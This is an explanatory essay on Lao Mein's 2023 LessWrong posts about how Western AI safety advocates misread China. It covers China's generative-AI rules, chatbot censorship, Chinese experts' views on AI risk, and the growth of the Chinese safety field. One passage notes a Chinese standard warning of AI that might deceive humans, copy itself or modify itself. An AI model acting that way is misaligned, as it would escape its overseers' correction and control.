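# Lao Mein's arguments on what Western AI safety advocates misread about China

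## Who is Lao Mein, and what were the 2023 posts answering?

Lao Mein is the pseudonym of a writer in China who posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In April and May 2023, Lao Mein published two short posts there about AI safety in China. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and on LessWrong it mostly means keeping very capable AI under human control. Lao Mein thought Western advocates of AI safety misunderstood China: they mistook Chinese regulation for a sign that China feared advanced AI, promoted their cause in a way that put Chinese people off, and hoped Beijing would join a halt in AI development when it had no reason to. The two posts drew more than a hundred comments, some from people who also knew China and disagreed.

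Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009. Users vote on posts and comments, which gives each one a score. Many users have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available and that funded AI safety early on. Lao Mein was telling the forum's mostly Western readers that they were making plans about China without understanding it.

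Little is public about Lao Mein's background. Lao Mein's LessWrong profile mentions a specialism in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, and lists posts from November 2022 onwards. In one of the first, Lao Mein asked how to start a programming career in the West. Later posts include work on glitch tokens, odd strings in a language model's vocabulary that make the model behave erratically. The profile also gives a "P(doom)", forum slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe, of 50%, on the grounds that it either happens or it doesn't. This is a joke, so it gives little indication of how worried Lao Mein is. Lao Mein doesn't claim any experience in Chinese politics or contact with officials in the profile or the 2023 posts. The closest thing to inside access is the family connections in academia and business mentioned in the second post, which Lao Mein thought might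 help in hiring AI researchers.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Zoe Williams, *Summaries of top forum posts (27th March to 16th April)*, 2023). People in the debate use "pause" to mean a halt like this, agreed among those who would otherwise be training more capable models.

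Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He added that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

So the proposal depended on China, and its supporters knew it. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an exasperated supporter of a pause repeatedly explains that almost nobody wants the United States to stop alone. The supporter quotes the activist group PauseAI, which asks for an international treaty and says that China must sign it. Campaigners who hold this position need some answer to whether China would sign, and in early 2023 there was little evidence to base one on.

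On 11 April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI. The draft would make companies responsible for what their public AI services produce and set strict requirements for training data, according to *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future*, a forum of specialists convened by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Some Western commentators quickly connected the draft with the pause. On the same day David Meyer of *Fortune* (2023) wrote about it under a headline that called it a chance to reconsider the six-month moratorium. On 24 April Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Import AI 326* (2023) that very different ideologies might end up in a "strange area of agreement" about investing in safety and alignment technology. His newsletter has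 many readers in the field.

Lao Mein's first post appeared the next day. It opens with people who were "somewhat optimistic" about a Chinese AI guideline and took it to mean that Beijing might join what Lao Mein calls an AI disarmament treaty, an agreement between states to limit AI development. Lao Mein names only Yudkowsky. According to Lao Mein, Yudkowsky had said that China was a decade behind the United States in its awareness of AI safety, and had expressed real hope that China might support a pause.

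Lao Mein's post refers to the document only as "this AI guideline from China". Williams's *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* (2023), a digest from the following week, identifies it as the CAC draft of 11 April. This is very probably right, since the timing fits and Lao Mein describes the document as regulation of AI data usage and training. But Lao Mein also calls it a PR statement, one of the lists of feel-good sentiments that Beijing publishes after any international event. That is an odd description of draft rules with a deadline for public comment, and it suggests that Lao Mein may not have read the draft closely.

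The optimism that Lao Mein was answering persisted. In April 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo that collects statements by Chinese officials and experts about humans losing control of AI. People still disagree, much as they did in 2023, about how much weight to give such statements.

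### What the two posts claim

In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (25 April 2023), Lao Mein makes roughly the following claims. The guideline does not show that Beijing would sign a treaty, and people who think it does don't understand China well. Nobody in China is talking about the guideline. Beijing probably sees near-term AI as a threat to stability, and it wants to win the AI race. Chinese scientists' use of safety language in their papers does not show that the country's intellectuals take the subject seriously. The Chinese forums for EA and AI safety consist mostly of expatriates and people outside China. The one significant AI safety organisation, Anyuan, does only field-building, which means recruiting and organising people to create a research field. Only one group does technical alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend,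 and its founder was paying for everything himself. Five years of field-building have not created a field. The community lacks people who can move between Western EA and Chinese technical circles, and the idea of EA itself repels most Chinese people. More hopefully, many bright students and recently laid-off researchers are looking for the next big thing.

The second post, *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (22 May 2023), is a revised summary of these views with more advice on what to do. Lao Mein guesses that 10 to 20 people in China have jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most in EA, and that fewer than ten people work on technical alignment. Lao Mein considers EA a toxic brand and argues that AI safety should cut its ties to it. The post recommends building the field by paying researchers very well for open-ended work, perhaps in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside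 AI models. Lao Mein thinks that hiring only people who promise never to work on making AI more capable offends Chinese researchers. On policy, Lao Mein believes that China's leaders listen to experts and tend to take ideas seriously, but that a treaty restricting AI is unlikely in the near term. China would accept one only if it secured Chinese superiority, possibly with American concessions over Taiwan. Lao Mein also cautions that Beijing is hard to predict, and could sign a treaty within six months, seize private graphics chips to build the next big model, or do both.

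Lao Mein supports AI safety, though the harsher lines in the posts could suggest otherwise if read alone. The first post ends with a request for ideas and for an invitation to a podcast. In the second, Lao Mein wants to enter the field immediately and expects to be more useful building it up in China than working in the United States, though only probably. Lao Mein had worked only at smaller companies, had a single semester of graduate study, and had just failed to get onto a degree programme, so the plan was to take online courses in machine learning for a year before asking anyone for funding. When a commenter on the second post asked how the Chinese government would respond to a well-funded safety project, Lao Mein expected no response and added, "If they cared at all about the subject, I wouldn't be so worried."

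### What kind of evidence this is

Nearly everything in the two posts is personal testimony. Lao Mein described how coworkers reacted to conversations about AI risk, and reported that most posts on the Chinese forums were in English and repeated Western ideas. There is no particular reason to doubt these observations, though they cover one person's workplaces and reading. The numbers are less certain. Lao Mein gave the figure of 10 to 20 safety jobs as a "best guess" and introduced an estimate of starting salaries for top machine-learning graduates with "I vaguely remember".

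The posts' claims about Beijing's intentions are weaker still. Living in China teaches a person a good deal about how colleagues respond to talk of charity, but much less about what the Politburo would accept in a treaty, since the Politburo does not discuss this in front of its citizens either. Here Lao Mein was reasoning from general knowledge of Chinese history and politics, as a foreign analyst would. Lao Mein more or less conceded this reliance on general knowledge when a critic in the second thread objected that nothing substantiated the idea of a China set on AI superiority at any cost. The reply began, "I really don't know what Beijing is going to do."

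Early in the first thread, the user simeon_c made the general complaint about sources. He was glad to have a local view but found almost no evidence and very little argument in the post. He said its claims were empirical, and that he could hardly change his mind without links to something like Chinese newspapers. Another user, ShenZhen, countered that this kind of knowledge comes from living in China and is hard to cite.

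Both of them have a point, but about different claims. If Lao Mein reports that Chinese acquaintances find it childish to go to college in order to change the world, there may well be no article to link to, and a local witness is useful for reporting such things. But "No one in China is talking about it" is a claim about public discussion in a country of 1.4 billion people, and an afternoon's search of the Chinese press or social media would have supported or refuted it. Lao Mein could have given sources for a fair number of the claims, including the makeup of the forums and the count of organisations, but did not.

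Lao Mein sometimes declined to argue. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction has brought many people to LessWrong, and readers asked why translating it into Chinese would be such a mistake. Lao Mein answered that one could not really explain this to someone without the cultural background, and asked them to take it on trust. The user Algon was willing to do so up to a point, but planned to ask some Chinese friends as well. Algon supposed that China must have a lot of bubbles, and warned that Lao Mein might be living in one without realising it.

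In the thread, a Westerner who had done business in China wrote that most of the post matched their own experience. Another commenter, who had last lived there in 2015, recognised some of the same attitudes but did not think they were dominant, and knew many young people who cared about equality and altruism. This commenter acknowledged being more out of touch with the country than Lao Mein was. Nobody in the exchange had a representative sample, so a reader cannot tell whose acquaintances are more typical.

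The votes are little evidence that the posts are accurate, because most of the voters couldn't check them. The first post has 254 points, the highest score of any post on Lao Mein's list, and 95 comments. The second has 105 points and 28 comments. Other LessWrong writers were still linking to the first post in 2024, including in an essay on whether racing China might be better than not racing. The votes and links show that the forum found the posts interesting and wanted a view from inside China.

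### After May 2023

Lao Mein intended to answer the complaint about sources on at least one subject. In the comments on the second post, Lao Mein promised a detailed post, "with a lot of citations", on why EA and altruism in general suit China badly. That post seems never to have appeared. No title matches it in the list of Lao Mein's posts, which runs to 12 September 2026.

Judging by their titles, none of Lao Mein's later posts returns to AI safety in China either. In June 2023 Lao Mein wrote about InternLM, a Chinese language model, and proposed that Yudkowsky go on the show of Glenn Beck, an American conservative broadcaster. Later posts cover genetic tests, a bacterium meant to prevent tooth decay, power plants as a limit on AI training, glitch tokens, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two posts from August and September 2026 are also on other subjects, one of them a security incident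 at the AI company Hugging Face. The profile now describes solo work on glitch tokens and on tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a language model, and it invites job offers. On this record, Lao Mein has neither withdrawn nor renewed the 2023 claims, but the list leaves out comments, so it would not show a change of mind expressed there.

Lao Mein's views visibly shifted on one point in the four weeks between the two posts. In April Lao Mein wrote that China punishes weird ideas much more harshly than America does, and mocked the idea that a scientist would take a proposal for an AI treaty to a friend in the Politburo. The Westerner with business experience replied that senior Chinese leaders are mostly engineers, who engage readily with technical arguments about safety, and Lao Mein endorsed the comment in full. In May Lao Mein argued that China's elites "think like engineers"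 and that AI safety seems less weird in China than in the West. The critic in the second thread told Lao Mein that the new post conflicted with the first.

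## Do China's AI rules and censorship show that Beijing fears advanced AI?

The draft rules that prompted Lao Mein's first post were mostly about what chatbots may tell people. Article 4(1) got the most attention. In Irene Zhang's translation (*China's New AI Regulations*, 2023), it required generated content to "embody the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues. It also prohibited content that incited separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, spread ethnic hatred, or contained anything violent, obscene or fake.

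Other articles in the draft covered how companies build and run their models. A provider was responsible for the legality of its training data and had to guarantee that the data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. It was liable for the model's output as if it had written the text itself. If the model gave a forbidden answer, the provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. In May 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, wrote that some provisions resembled democratic ones, such as a right to complain about generated content that infringes on a person's privacy. It also saw a clear intention to tighten state control over information, and noted that the draft did not cover the government's own use of AI. No article dealt with a model escaping its makers' control.

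### Lao Mein's argument

Lao Mein first denied that the document mattered, calling it public relations and saying that people in China were busy complaining that Baidu's chatbot was so much worse than ChatGPT. Even if officials turned every guideline into law and enforced it strictly, Lao Mein argued, China would then have some rules on AI data and training, which would not show whether it was willing to limit AI by treaty. Lao Mein thought the most likely motive for such rules was fear that near-term AI would disturb social stability, and compared them to a country's regulation of its nuclear power stations, which does not show much willingness to reduce its nuclear weapons.

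The weakest part of Lao Mein's argument is the claim that nobody in China was discussing the document. China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* reports that many experts proposed improvements to the draft. In an article subtitled with the quotation "Let's just treat it as a beautiful vision for humanity," Irene Zhang asks whether officials could enforce the rules at all. So specialists were discussing the draft, and at least one shared Lao Mein's low opinion of it. Lao Mein's coworkers may well have ignored it. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on whether people discussed the draft, since Lao Mein went on to assume full enforcement.

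The evidence better supports stability as the motive. China had regulated recommendation algorithms in late 2021 and deepfakes in early 2023, so the draft was the next in a series of rules about online content. The Carnegie Endowment (July 2023) described how regulators reuse tools from one set of rules in the next, such as the algorithm registry, where companies file information about their systems.

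Later worries have also been about immediate social problems. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that a public outcry over robotaxis in Wuhan made officials take seriously both job losses from AI and the public's fear of them. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. According to a University of Cologne blog on the rules, Chinese regulators now treat users' emotional dependence as a separate category of risk.

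### Who read the rules as fear of AI?

The LessWrong user RobertM doubted that Lao Mein was answering anyone in particular. RobertM had the impression that people working on AI governance welcomed the rules because American companies would have less reason to rush if China slowed itself down. RobertM had not seen anyone serious trace the rules to concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Lao Mein replied that the optimism came from people who needed Google Translate to read the document, and cited Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and had concluded that the evidence pointed to "an eager partner in a negotiation".

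Elsewhere Mowshowitz was more careful about motives. In *AI #8*, from April 2023, he called the draft rules "crippling restrictions" on China's ability to develop language models. OpenAI had just said it was not training GPT-5, and Mowshowitz wrote that both sides had "for their own internal reasons" done something "not entirely unlike a pause". This does not imply that the CAC is afraid of AI, and it is close to the reading RobertM described. Even Meyer, who had connected the draft with the moratorium, called its contents "pretty much the kind of rules you'd expect to come from Beijing".

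The phrase about an eager partner goes further, because it is an inference from what China does at home to what it would agree to abroad. Lao Mein was right to object to that inference. But this was one phrase from one writer, whereas the first post had presented the view as more common among people who follow AI risk.

Another commenter in the thread thought Lao Mein had missed the point by arguing about motives. In the commenter's view, if the rules meant anything, they put a bureaucratic obstacle in the way of very capable AI, which would reduce the danger whatever the CAC intended. The commenter asked who in China would be responsible for stopping the official rules from blocking a competitive project, and what that person would gain by doing it. The answer depends on how officials treated the industry afterwards.

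### How good is the nuclear analogy?

simeon_c, who had complained about the lack of sources, also rejected the comparison with nuclear power. Domestic regulation was "definitely a signal" of willingness to reduce arms, he wrote, without elaborating.

He and Lao Mein disagreed less than it seemed. Lao Mein had written that domestic regulation is "not a strong signal", which allows for a weak one. The strength of a signal depends on how much more likely it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese government afraid of losing control of AI would certainly have published a draft like this one, and that a government worried only about speech would have had a 90% chance of doing so. The draft would then multiply the odds that Beijing was afraid by about 1.1. Someone who started at 10% would move to about 11%, which is some evidence but far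 too little to base a treaty on.

For nuclear power, the two likelihoods are almost equal. Lao Mein made this point by telling RobertM that all states will eventually have some nuclear regulation. States have regulated their reactors both while cutting their arsenals, as the United States and Russia did, and while building new warheads, as India and Pakistan did. AI rules were much rarer in early 2023, so China's draft was a bit more informative than a nuclear regulator would be. However, China had already regulated algorithms and deepfakes, so a draft on chatbots was easy to predict without assuming any fear of advanced AI.

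Another weakness of the analogy is that a power reactor and a warhead are different machines, whereas the large model behind a consumer chatbot is what a pause would stop companies from training. Domestic AI rules can therefore have some of the same effects as a treaty, and they give officials practice they would need to enforce one. This suggests that China could carry out a treaty, but Lao Mein was writing about whether it wanted to.

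The content of the rules matters more than their existence. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a later LessWrong post, argues that China could make its calls for international cooperation more credible by passing binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, a California law on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. It adds that American leaders have little reason to take Chinese speeches about safety seriously while all of China's leading AI companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI, Elon Musk's company. By this standard, the 2023 draft was a poor signal because it concerned other risks.

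### Did the CAC want to slow AI down?

In response to Lao Mein's explanation based on social stability, one commenter suggested that fear of instability might itself be a reason for Beijing to sign a treaty. Lao Mein answered, among other things, that language models could not destabilise China in the near term, and that spam and propaganda were not much of a problem because people have to submit their real-life ID to post on Chinese sites.

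This doesn't fit easily with the motive that the post gives for the rules. Lao Mein may have thought that Beijing was worried about something that wasn't dangerous, but did not put it that way. The reply is also too narrow. Real-name registration helps the police find whoever posts a forbidden text. It does nothing when a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to a user who never posts it, a case that the draft's rules on output cover. It also doesn't help with job losses.

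The user ChristianKl asked why the CAC had proposed rules that made it harder to train large language models if such models posed no threat. Developers built models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 from huge amounts of text scraped from the internet, and no company could guarantee that all of it was lawful and accurate. Taken literally, the data rules could have blocked such models in China. ChristianKl concluded that the CAC must see reasons to slow down progress on language models.

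The argument is clever, but it assumes that the CAC intended this effect. An internet regulator that has spent years demanding truthful and lawful content from websites might well demand the same of training data without working out the effect on the industry. Its intent can be judged by what happened after companies and experts explained the problem.

The CAC and six other agencies published the final rules, the Interim Measures, in July 2023. Providers no longer had to guarantee that their data was true and accurate, only to take effective measures to improve it. The final text also dropped the three-month deadline for retraining and the draft's own scale of fines. It exempted companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so under these rules a laboratory could train a model of any size and study it privately.

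Regulators who wanted to slow the training of capable models would be unlikely to write that exemption. The Interim Measures, which the legal publication Lawfare describes as China's primary regulation of generative AI, kept the demand for socialist values. The revision therefore kept control over speech but loosened the rules on development, roughly as Lao Mein's account would predict. ChristianKl could still be right about the CAC itself, even though Beijing as a whole chose the softer rules. The ministries for science and industry were among the agencies that signed the final text, and they may have overruled a regulator that cared less about speed.

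According to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, the legal scholar argues that China combines strict control of information with regulation that favours the industry, because the government wants both stability and innovation. Yin Hejun, the science minister, made a similar point in the CAC's magazine, writing that China should avoid "suppressing innovation due to improper governance".

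### What censorship did to Chinese models

The CAC does enforce the part about speech. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and other companies to submit their models to a government review. Officials asked each model batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping, to check that it embodied core socialist values. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces the article.

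Companies also use a technical standard from early 2024 for their own checks. Most of it concerns forbidden content, but it includes one passage on the need for caution about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. This passage is much better evidence of concern about advanced AI than anything in the 2023 draft, and Lao Mein could not have known of it. However, the standard has detailed tests for political content and none for these abilities.

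In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied how Chinese chatbot services meet their legal obligations. They say in their slides that training a model to refuse sensitive questions is not necessarily reliable enough for strict control, so blocking by third parties plays an important role. Services such as WeChat have spent years developing ways to block particular content. Language models are harder to moderate than a messaging app because they are trained on enormous amounts of text, can generate false information, and produce their answers piece by piece.

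Models from China refuse politically sensitive questions more often than foreign models do. The gap shrinks on less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability cannot fully explain it. The language of the question matters less than the model's country of origin. These comparisons are observational, so they cannot prove that regulation causes the refusals, though it is the obvious explanation.

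In early 2023 many people in the West expected China's rules and censorship to hold back its AI much more, and Mowshowitz used the word "crippling". That June, Helen Toner and her co-writers argued in *Foreign Affairs* that there was no need to fear an imminent Chinese surge in language models, because Chinese teams often failed to keep up with work done elsewhere. Their article, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, was a reply to the warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that regulating American companies might let China get ahead.

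Lao Mein noticed evidence to the contrary in the same month. *InternLM* (2023) summarises the technical report on a Chinese model with 104 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The developers reported that the model matched GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge. Lao Mein suspected that they had tuned it for standardised exams and noted that it was bad at mathematics, but still thought that China was narrowing its gap with America in algorithms. The post doesn't mention censorship.

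ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* later found that tighter control of content made chatbots noticeably worse at open-ended questions, but that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on subjects that did not trigger the censors. By autumn 2026, Moonshot, one of the companies the CAC had reviewed, had released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison reported on his weblog that it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own benchmarks.

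The commenter asked who in China would stop the rules from blocking a competitive project. Seven agencies removed much of that risk themselves when they rewrote the draft, and companies learned to censor their products while they kept training larger models. Censorship gives Beijing a practical interest in making models behave as intended, the overlap Clark had pointed to in his newsletter, but that interest doesn't show that Beijing believes a more capable model might escape human control.

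## Do Chinese people and experts take AI risk seriously, and who could persuade them?

In the comments on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein wrote that AI safety "isn't even a weird concept here", and that people in China talk about it, think it over briefly and mostly forget it, as they would a new book by the American investor Peter Thiel. Lao Mein's coworkers seldom denied the problem or played it down. They usually said that it sounded really interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid a lot, then shrugged and went back to work.

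The complaint in the first post that China's intellectuals don't take the subject seriously therefore means that they give it no priority. On this account, more argument would achieve little, because people already accept the argument and lack only a reason to spend their careers on the problem. One reader thought Westerners behaved similarly, except that Americans then talk themselves out of believing in the risk so they can feel good about the money.

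Lao Mein wasn't entirely consistent about how weird AI safety seems in China. *AI Safety in China* describes the subject as less weird there than in the West, but it also compares an American proposal for an AI treaty to the Saudi king asking the US president to restrict social media to prevent the end times, which any president would find very weird. Perhaps an engineer can find an idea interesting that a government would find bizarre as a basis for foreign policy, but Lao Mein did not make that distinction.

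### The public

Surveys show that Chinese people are optimistic about AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

This result is weak evidence about Lao Mein's claim, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still believe that it has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. It also doesn't show whether people in China have heard of the risk and forgotten it or whether most have never heard of it. Asterisk warns that outsiders may not be able to tell optimism from fear among the many Chinese people who lived through a wave of job losses in the 1990s. Censors have also removed posts about self-driving car crashes, so Chinese respondents may have seen less bad news than Americans.

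Haoxing Du, the commenter who had last lived in China in 2015, said the magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had recently interviewed her about AI safety. The interview got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and a few readers contacted her because they were interested in EA or AI safety. She meant this small piece of evidence as a correction to Lao Mein, and on altruism it is one. On AI risk the two agree more than they seem to, because Lao Mein would have predicted a friendly reception. The number of views also doesn't show how many readers still thought about the subject a month later.

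### The experts

Lao Mein warned Western readers not to make much of what Chinese scientists write in their papers, because these scientists are used to dealing with Western colleagues and know which words, such as "diversity" and "inclusion", help to get a paper published. On this view, a statement in a paper by someone at Peking University did not show that the Chinese intelligentsia was worried about AI risk.

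Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, is one of the better counterexamples. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, he wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that could surpass humans, and admitted that it might be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

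Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, gave a similar warning in a 2022 speech, before ChatGPT came out. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only once they approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He had deepfakes and unreliable neural networks in mind more than extinction. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

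Most of the statements collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese and appeared on local platforms. Many come from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. This is strong evidence against the theory that scientists say these things to please Western journals. The essay allows that some may want to be seen as part of a global class of farsighted technologists, especially those who took up the subject recently and say little of substance. Careful professors also avoid contradicting the Party. But experts have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a view, so their choice of subject gives some indication of what they think.

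In May 2023, just after Lao Mein's posts, leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. A commenter on the second post asked whether this changed Lao Mein's sense of how receptive the Chinese establishment was, but got no reply. A year later Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, told a large AI conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

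*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces worries about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts back to at least the late 2010s, but describes the worried experts as a minority in a policy world still heavily focused on development. Lao Mein was probably right about the typical Chinese intellectual in 2023 but overlooked an unusually senior group of exceptions. The omission matters because Lao Mein himself argues that senior experts have most of the influence over Chinese policy.

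### Why not effective altruism?

Even if Chinese people accept the argument about AI risk, Lao Mein was sure that EA could not persuade them to act on it. When a reader doubted that Chinese people could object to doing good, Lao Mein replied, "Yes. We hold volunteering in contempt." Lao Mein explained that people admire someone who works extra hard at their own job, but consider it childish to volunteer at a charity, because nobody would give away labour that was worth anything. They also think donors are naive. Many of them remember living on much less, and Lao Mein had managed well enough on $12,000 a year, so they see no reason to give money to people who are better off than that. This is a strange objection to EA, since its global health charities mostly help people who live on far less than $12,000 a year.

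In another comment, Lao Mein wrote that mind uploading and life extension were much easier to sell in China than ending factory farming, because people found the altruism embarrassing, not the technology. Lao Mein added that a person selling altruism probably belonged to a doomsday cult, and gave Catholicism as an example.

Other commenters tried to explain this contempt for altruism. One thought that most Chinese families could remember being duped by sophisticated people who claimed to be morally superior. ChristianKl suggested that Communist campaigns to make people altruistic had mostly taught them to pretend to be. Commenters also discussed a Nanjing case in which a man took an old woman to hospital after she fell, and she successfully sued him for her medical costs. Fear of a lawsuit is a reason not to help a stranger, but it is different from contempt for altruism and would hardly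 stop anyone from funding research.

Several people raised good objections. Du, who knew many altruistic young Chinese people, pointed out that such people are not mainstream in the West either. Victor Lecomte cited the ideals of service in Confucian thought and the Party's own teaching, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that altruism is foreign to China. Someone else noted that EA also regards volunteering at a local charity as naive, so its ideas might hold up if expressed in a different tone.

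Everyone in this debate argued from acquaintances and anecdotes, so it doesn't settle how altruistic Chinese people are. Lao Mein's practical advice depends only on the claim that AI safety doesn't need EA, and the examples of the Chinese scientists above support that claim. Huang came to the subject by thinking about how to copy the human brain, and Zhang came to it through the unreliability of neural networks. Neither presented it as charity.

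One commenter gave a useful test while discussing Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. An eccentric messenger is worth using if it attracts the people the field needs and repels only those who would have dismissed the subject anyway. The commenter thought both conditions roughly held in the West, where programmers and fans of niche fiction overlap. Going by Lao Mein's account, the first condition failed in China, and the second may have too. The same test applies to EA. If Chinese engineers will listen to a plain argument about AI, EA's views on charity and farm animals give them extra reasons to stop listening.

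Lao Mein makes a more specific complaint about what *AI Safety in China* calls "purity tests" in hiring, which require researchers to promise never to work on AI capabilities. Lao Mein writes that Chinese researchers find this promise repugnant but doesn't explain why. Requiring it would obstruct the rest of the plan because capabilities work is the obvious alternative career for most of the graduates and laid-off researchers Lao Mein wanted to recruit. Without this requirement, however, a donor may pay to teach someone how models work, and that person may then take the knowledge to a company racing to build bigger ones. Lao Mein doesn't discuss this risk.

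ryan_b proposed promoting AI safety with Party slogans, and Lao Mein dismissed the idea. Later events were kinder to it. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues note that its name builds on the official formula of giving equal weight to development and safety. The English name puts safety first. The Chinese name puts development first, probably because that sounds better at home. A slogan may not have persuaded anybody that AI is dangerous, but official language seems to have helped people who already thought so to build something the Party could accept.

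### Lao Mein's remedy

Lao Mein's alternative was to pay people to work on technical alignment. Without well-paid researchers, Lao Mein argued, AI safety sounded like play-acting. Lao Mein guessed in the second post that fewer than ten people in China were doing technical alignment work, and described in the comments a "gut feeling" that ten college graduates doing it in Shanghai would build more of a field than ten expatriates doing field-building in Beijing.

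This would not have cost much by the standards of AI. Lao Mein thought that competent graduates with skills Western companies would hire for cost about $30,000 a year or more, and that $50,000 to $100,000 was high pay for someone with a doctorate. Hiring ten people would at least double the number working in technical alignment, and their salaries would total between $300,000 and $1 million a year. These estimates are not entirely consistent, because Lao Mein also vaguely remembered that the best machine-learning graduates start at over $100,000. Star researchers would cost "probably a few million" each.

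The salaries were meant to raise the field's prestige, since well-paid researchers would tell their friends. More able people would then join, and some would become experts whom the elite respects. Their opinion would reach the leadership, which Lao Mein believed makes its decisions on expert advice. Lao Mein also hoped the research would help solve alignment, but considered changing elite opinion more important, and more urgent because it would take a long time.

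The last step got support from lionhearted, the Westerner with business experience whose comment on China's engineer-leaders Lao Mein had endorsed. lionhearted added that emotional appeals, especially from Western intellectuals, did not move these leaders. To lionhearted, they seemed good at recognizing credible experts and able to act fast once they had decided. As an example of that speed, lionhearted recalled paying rent with shoeboxes of banknotes not long before China went nearly cashless.

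A critic of the second post asked why China's leaders couldn't judge the case for themselves, since someone can explain it in under ten minutes without technical language. The critic blamed the lack of Chinese safety work almost entirely on the language barrier. Lao Mein replied that the ten-minute versions aren't convincing, and that "No sane politician would distrust their experts over online hysteria." Lao Mein's position is stronger, because most leaders, in any country, hear short alarming arguments about many subjects and ask their advisers which ones to believe. Translation alone would do little if those advisers were unconvinced.

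Algon objected to an earlier step, because plenty of people will say they would do safety work for a good salary, and other attempts at field-building had already brought in people who made no progress on the central problem. Algon thought recruits had to understand what makes alignment hard, which many clever people don't, but did not have to join the LessWrong community. The 2021 paper by Huang and his colleagues suggests that the worry is reasonable. It recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AI human values, but its next paragraph calls this extremely difficult and names emulating a whole human brain as the only way to do it. Lao Mein could answer that the first hires mattered mainly for prestige, but poor work would damage that too, because other researchers read papers before they admire the people who wrote them.

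Money was short. The founder who was paying for China's only technical alignment group couldn't navigate Western non-profit funding and wasn't getting money from Chinese EA members either. Lao Mein theorized that each side assumed the other would have been in touch if the group needed funding. Zhu Xiaohu, who replied in the thread, had an unfunded group too. If a working group could not find a donor, the advice to hire ten graduates was at least aimed at a real lack of funding.

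### How the field grew

Chinese AI safety has grown well beyond the 10 to 20 jobs Lao Mein guessed at. Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, has one of the country's biggest and best groups of safety researchers, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, and does much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Other Chinese scientists have written comprehensive surveys of alignment methods and built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Zeng Yi, a professor who signed the extinction statement, runs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed a Chinese set of safety commitments.

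AI safety has also gained enough prestige in China that, in 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the country's official AI safety institute. Websites appeared that claimed to represent one.

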